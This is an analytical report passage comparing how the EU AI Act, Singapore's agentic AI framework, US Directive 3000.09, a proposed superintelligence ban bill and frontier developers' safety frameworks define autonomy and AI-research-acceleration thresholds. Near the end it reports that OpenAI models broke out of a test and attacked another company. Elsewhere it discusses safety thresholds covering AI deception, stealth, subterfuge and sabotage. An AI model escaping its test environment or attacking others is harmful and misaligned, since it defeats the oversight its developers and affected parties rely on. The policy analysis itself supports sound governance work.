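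A fixed compute threshold and a definition based on the most advanced models will also cover different models over time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it two years later. It can do as much harm as before, and its compute still exceeds the threshold, but its capabilities no longer match those of the best models. The compute presumption keeps it in the group, and its provider could cite the relative definition to argue for its removal.

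The EU has been slower to address agents by name. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems without changing Article 3(1) or the compute figure. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no dedicated governance framework for agentic AI in the EU or the United States. The only one they knew of was Singapore's.

### Singapore's description of an agent

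Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, as quoted by Raji and Bashir, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but offers some common features. Agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps to achieve a goal that a user has set.

The Singapore description's "some degree" resembles the EU's "varying levels", but "usually" makes it looser, because a system could lack one of the features and still be an agent. Its requirement of several steps does exclude a chatbot that answers a single question, but the EU definition includes such a chatbot. A home-made script that does no planning would presumably fall outside both.

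A loose description suits the framework because it is voluntary. An organisation that wrongly decides its product isn't an agent misses some advice but commits no offence under the framework. The advice treats risk as a profile. Organisations should consider what data an agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, whether people can undo its actions, and how much it decides alone. An organisation worried about an irreversible payment can restrict payments without working out how agentic the product is overall.

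### One function of a weapon

The US Defense Department took a narrower approach in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system by a single function. Once activated, the weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition still applies if a person is watching and can stop the weapon.

This fits the Defense Science Board's complaint about giving one autonomy level to a whole vehicle. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself isn't an autonomous weapon if a person selects its targets, but a stationary gun that selects its own targets is. Learning, planning and the range of tasks don't affect whether a system counts. The ordinary meaning of the words doesn't settle every case either. A landmine arguably fits because it needs no operator once laid, but the Directive excludes mines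 by name.

Selection is also a matter of degree. The Directive treats a missile as semi-autonomous if it homes in on a single ship chosen by the operator, or if it picks among a specific group of targets the operator has selected. The larger and vaguer the group, the more of the selection the missile does. The operator has clearly selected the targets if the group is three identified ships, but "any ship in this sea" would leave the selection to the missile. The Directive sets no number of targets at which selection passes from the operator to the missile.

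Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Directive exempts some defences that operators supervise, such as shipboard guns that intercept incoming missiles. Commanders and operators of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard, like oversight under the AI Act, is a matter of degree but has no defined scale. A weapon's category determines who must review it, and the reviewers then judge how much human control is enough.

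### A ban based on any one trait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would attach much heavier consequences to its categories. It isn't law, and the Associated Press considers it unlikely to pass Congress. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. The definition also includes AI that developers could easily modify to do so, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The difference between matching and exceeding could decide whether the bill covers a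 system that is as good as a skilled person at most work.

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that the term covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

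The bill's list of six traits looks like a profile, but a system needs only one of them to meet the definition, however weak it is on the other five. The AI Agent Index uses the opposite rule, under which a system has to pass every test. The bill's rule needs no weights, which avoids the main difficulty with composite scores, but each trait then needs its own clear boundary.

Several of the bill's criteria don't have a clear threshold. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie if asked, so a capacity to deceive humans could cover nearly all of them. "Greatly accelerate" needs a baseline and a number. Reason argues that "automate" needs neither and that the bill would already outlaw the leading laboratories' models. Some evidence supports this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing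 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

A defender of the bill could reply that "the process" of AI research means all of it, so 26% isn't enough. GovAI treats full automation as something some experts expect within a few years. A court could adopt either reading, so a developer can't tell from the text alone whether its model is legal.

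The sponsors may have partly intended the definition to cover current models. When they announced the bill, they described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. But Casar, one of the sponsors, told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI systems. If the deception trait covers ordinary chatbots, the definition is broader than his account suggests.

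### The same word for different objects

The table compares the definitions. A single legal instrument can combine several forms. For example, the AI Act supplements a scalar proxy with a profile.

| Instrument | What it defines | Form | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | An AI system | Category, with a graded word for one condition | Providers at first, then authorities and courts | Little by itself, with further duties for some uses |
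| AI Act, Article 51 | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Category, using a cut-off on a scalar proxy | The provider counts compute and the Commission decides disputes | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Grounds for designating other models | Profile without weights | The Commission | The same duties as Article 51 |
| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon system | Category, based on one function | Defense Department officials | Senior review, with exemptions |
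| Singapore's framework | Agentic AI | Loose category, then a profile of risks | The organisation | Voluntary safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Superintelligence and its precursors | Category, where any one listed trait is enough | Probably the new department and the courts | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

Suppose a company sells a research agent in Europe, Singapore and the United States. When asked to make a language model cheaper to run, the agent plans experiments, edits code, starts training runs overnight and reports in the morning, without asking permission at any point. The agent's own underlying model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

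The agent is an AI system under Article 3(1), but its model falls below the compute threshold, so the provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. The agent isn't a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply. It is clearly agentic under Singapore's definition. The American bill would probably ban it, because the agent's job is to automate AI research. Changing one fact at a time shows which facts matter under each definition.

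| Change to the research agent | AI Act | Singapore's framework | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks permission before every command | No change in category | Still an agent, with less risk | Probably still banned, because the capacity remains |
| Its model gets 30% more training compute | Presumption of systemic risk, at 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations | No change | No change |
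| The company uses it only to screen job applicants | Normally high-risk | Still an agent, with different risks | Probably still banned |

Adding approval prompts would lower the agent's level on every autonomy scale based on the user's role, but it wouldn't move the agent across any legal boundary in the table. The bill concerns what a system could do, and the AI Act's main boundaries concern how developers built it, how much compute they used and what it is for. Only the voluntary framework takes direct account of how much freedom the agent has.

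The definitions in Article 3(1) and the Directive each fit a weapon that the other doesn't. They therefore can't be two cut-offs on a single scale of autonomy, because every system above the higher cut-off would also be above the lower one. A drone that uses machine learning to plan its route but leaves the choice of targets to a person fits the wording of Article 3(1), though the Act exempts purely military systems. It isn't an autonomous weapon under the Directive. An older gun that fires at incoming missiles by following rules that engineers wrote is an autonomous weapon under the Directive, but it doesn't infer anything in the Commission's sense, so it doesn't fit Article 3(1).

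### Bright lines and graded duties

A training-compute threshold can be a useful legal boundary, although it is a crude measure of danger. It gives developers certainty, because a company can calculate its compute before training starts, budget for the legal duties and notify the regulator on time. An official can check the calculation against records of chips and running time. Capabilities are much harder to establish in advance, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about them even after months of tests.

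The drawback of a threshold is that nearly identical systems get very different treatment. The presumption applies to a model trained with 10.1 × 10²⁴ operations but not to one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴, though no test might tell them apart. The threshold also rewards developers for cutting compute just enough to fall below it. Suppose the duties cost €5 million a year. A developer 1% above the threshold can save the full amount by cutting compute by slightly more than 1%. If the cost instead rose in proportion to compute, reaching €5 million at the threshold, the same cut would save only about €50,000.

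Graded duties give companies less incentive to keep a system just below a legal threshold. They also suit borderline systems better, because a company can add a little oversight when an agent gets a little more freedom. But a duty that rises in proportion to autonomy needs a scale with meaningful distances between levels, and no existing scale has them. In practice, legislators write "appropriate" or "commensurate" and leave the amount to judgement, so a cautious company may do much more than a careless one with the same product.

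Article 51 of the EU AI Act is a reasonable compromise because its compute threshold is not always decisive. Providers can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below it that should have been included. This works only if officials have the staff and information to examine models below the threshold, since developers have little reason to draw attention to them.

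The case for the bill's approach depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to raise a false alarm. Suppose a laboratory tests a harmless system for the six precursor traits, and each test independently has a 10% chance of wrongly finding its trait. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A rule that required all six traits would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would let through a system that could help design a biological weapon and had no other trait on the list. People who think a single missed system could destroy humanity have good reason to accept many false alarms.

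When a law carries prison terms, people need to know in advance what would make them criminals. Reason notes that the penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher who kept working on a model knowing that it might have one of the traits could face them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants lawmakers to confront superintelligence, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

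The bill could keep a broad list of traits if it let the new department designate systems after testing them, and punished only those who continued to develop or run a designated system. Officials could then judge borderline cases on a full profile, and developers would know exactly when the criminal law applied. But this would delay enforcement. The bill covers systems that a company uses only internally, and a laboratory could use such a system to speed up its own research for months before anyone outside had tested it.

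## Autonomy thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that can automate AI research. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out how each company will respond as its models become more dangerous, already include thresholds for much the same ability. The companies single out AI research because a model that speeds it up could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

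The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (April 2026). The table paraphrases the thresholds closest to autonomy, with Google DeepMind's taken from its September 2025 version.

| Company | Threshold | Evidence | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
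| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress in AI doubles, probably because of automation | Whatever analysis makes a strong case, published in risk reports | Logging of all critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment assessments and outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tests and expert judgement, which an internal advisory group reviews | Stronger security |
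| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI development, or could do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

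None of the three companies now has a threshold for autonomy alone. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a "model autonomy" category with four levels. The 2025 edition replaced that category with one for AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the new edition also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold.

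Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in 2025. Version 3.1 combines AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and adds a level for stealth and situational awareness.

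In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

These thresholds mostly concern AI's effect on research, which is distinct from agency. A chatbot that only answered researchers' questions could double the pace of progress without acting unsupervised. An agent that ran on rented servers for a year but was bad at research would cross none of the thresholds in the table.

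### What a cut-off needs from a scale

Developers can apply a threshold even if they rank systems poorly far from it, but they need to rank systems near it accurately, because a small error there could put a system on the wrong side. For OpenAI's High threshold, judges could just compare the model's help with a good engineer's.

To set a safety margin, a company also has to know how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions in one domain. Forecasting when a model will reach the threshold also requires knowing the remaining distance, as well as how fast the model is approaching it.

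A cut-off on the rate of progress also needs meaningful distances between scores, even though it gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 at the start of one year, 110 at the end of it and 130 a year later. The annual gain has doubled, from 10 points to 20. If we relabel the top score as 120, the models rank in the same order but progress hasn't accelerated. Ordinal scores, which only rank the models, therefore can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled. OpenAI's Critical threshold has this problem too, because someone must decide which later improvement is as large as the step from one 2024 model to the next.

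Other thresholds combine several conditions. Anthropic has one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. This threshold comes closer to agency than the research thresholds do. It uses a profile but doesn't add up the scores, so nobody has to choose weights, and more autonomy can't make up for a lack of access. The same model could meet the conditions inside Anthropic, where it helps train its successors, but not on a hobbyist's laptop.

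### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic's acceleration threshold also combines several conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate were 10 points a year and the fastest 14, progress would have to reach 28 points a year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that tripled its rate of progress purely by buying more chips would not meet the threshold. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

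A footnote in the policy defines "double". If a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Anthropic is in effect measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, where each ninefold improvement is an equal step.

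Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In the footnote's example, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour, because the rate grows only with the square root of labour.

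Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithms, which gives four to nine times for labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' labour would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's clarification of the threshold in April 2026 therefore mattered. Readers had noticed that the previous wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could refer either to capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant capabilities.

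### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

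| Question | What METR could publish | Where judgement entered |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress now? | 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Which models, dates and curves to use |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with most of the reasons redacted | How to separate AI's help from other causes |
| Will progress keep accelerating? | No clear bottlenecks, with the analysis redacted | How to read evidence with several plausible interpretations |
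| What will future models do? | No figures, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts | How far to trust those forecasts |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the first figure. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

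Even within Anthropic, the estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-off jump would raise the year's average but give no reason to expect further acceleration, which Anthropic's threshold requires.

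The baseline is uncertain too. Recent progress on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. But Anthropic attributed the speed-up in 2025 mainly to causes other than AI. If its fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI had been 18 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6.

All these ratios also assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes for Epoch's version. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relied less on any single index. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. This makes it more likely that progress has sped up, but doesn't establish that its rate has doubled.

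METR's estimate of how much of the increase is due to AI is the least certain of its published figures. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the baseline. That could still meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute.

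### How Anthropic decided the threshold was met

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave this estimate with less confidence and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

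Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the 2 November version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

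One day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a rate of progress, which belongs to a company and its series of models. That rate depends on the company's staff and chips as well as its AI. The same model might double the rate at Anthropic and barely affect it at a firm with few chips for experiments.

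Anthropic has a good reason to count expected acceleration. It notes in its filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark may add its safeguards too late. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that it previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

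However, this also makes the determination hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing names no specific future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the expected acceleration. Anthropic also withheld its forecasts from METR's public report. Cotra, who saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who required an observed factor of at least two could have concluded from the same 1.9 figure that it hadn't.

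So far, crossing the threshold has had few visible consequences. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications and will publish further reports. It had launched its planned security projects by April, and its policy doesn't require it to stop training or releasing models. Its more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following them alone. Declaring a threshold like this one early therefore does a company little harm. OpenAI would have to halt development if it declared its Critical threshold met, so it may be less willing to do so on borderline evidence.

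### Whether the thresholds are too vague to test

Critics argue that no evidence could clearly show that developers had crossed their own thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI doesn't explain how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from a model that is already superhuman at narrower tasks. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement. Anthropic's threshold is more specific, but it still depends on words such as "plausible", "substantially" and "likely".

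The vagueness has already caused disputes. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted experts who disagreed about whether this crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. For another model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard when measurements near the threshold are unreliable, because it makes uncertainty a reason for caution. But two companies with the same threshold and evidence can reach opposite conclusions if only one uses this standard.

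Developers reply that a fixed test can become useless or misleading within a year or two. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it tested models for autonomy on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. METR later estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic judged that this model could not fully automate entry-level AI research. If that judgement was right, a threshold fixed at eight hours would have produced a false alarm.

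That example doesn't fully answer the critics, because the judgement was hard to check. Anthropic admitted at the time that ruling out the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence. METR also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

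Developers could keep some flexibility about tests and still commit to other details in advance. Anthropic could publish its baseline rate, which models it will count and how it will fit the trend, and let an outside evaluator with full access apply them. It could also state who bears the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would meet the threshold if the company had to rule out a doubling, but not if someone had to demonstrate one.
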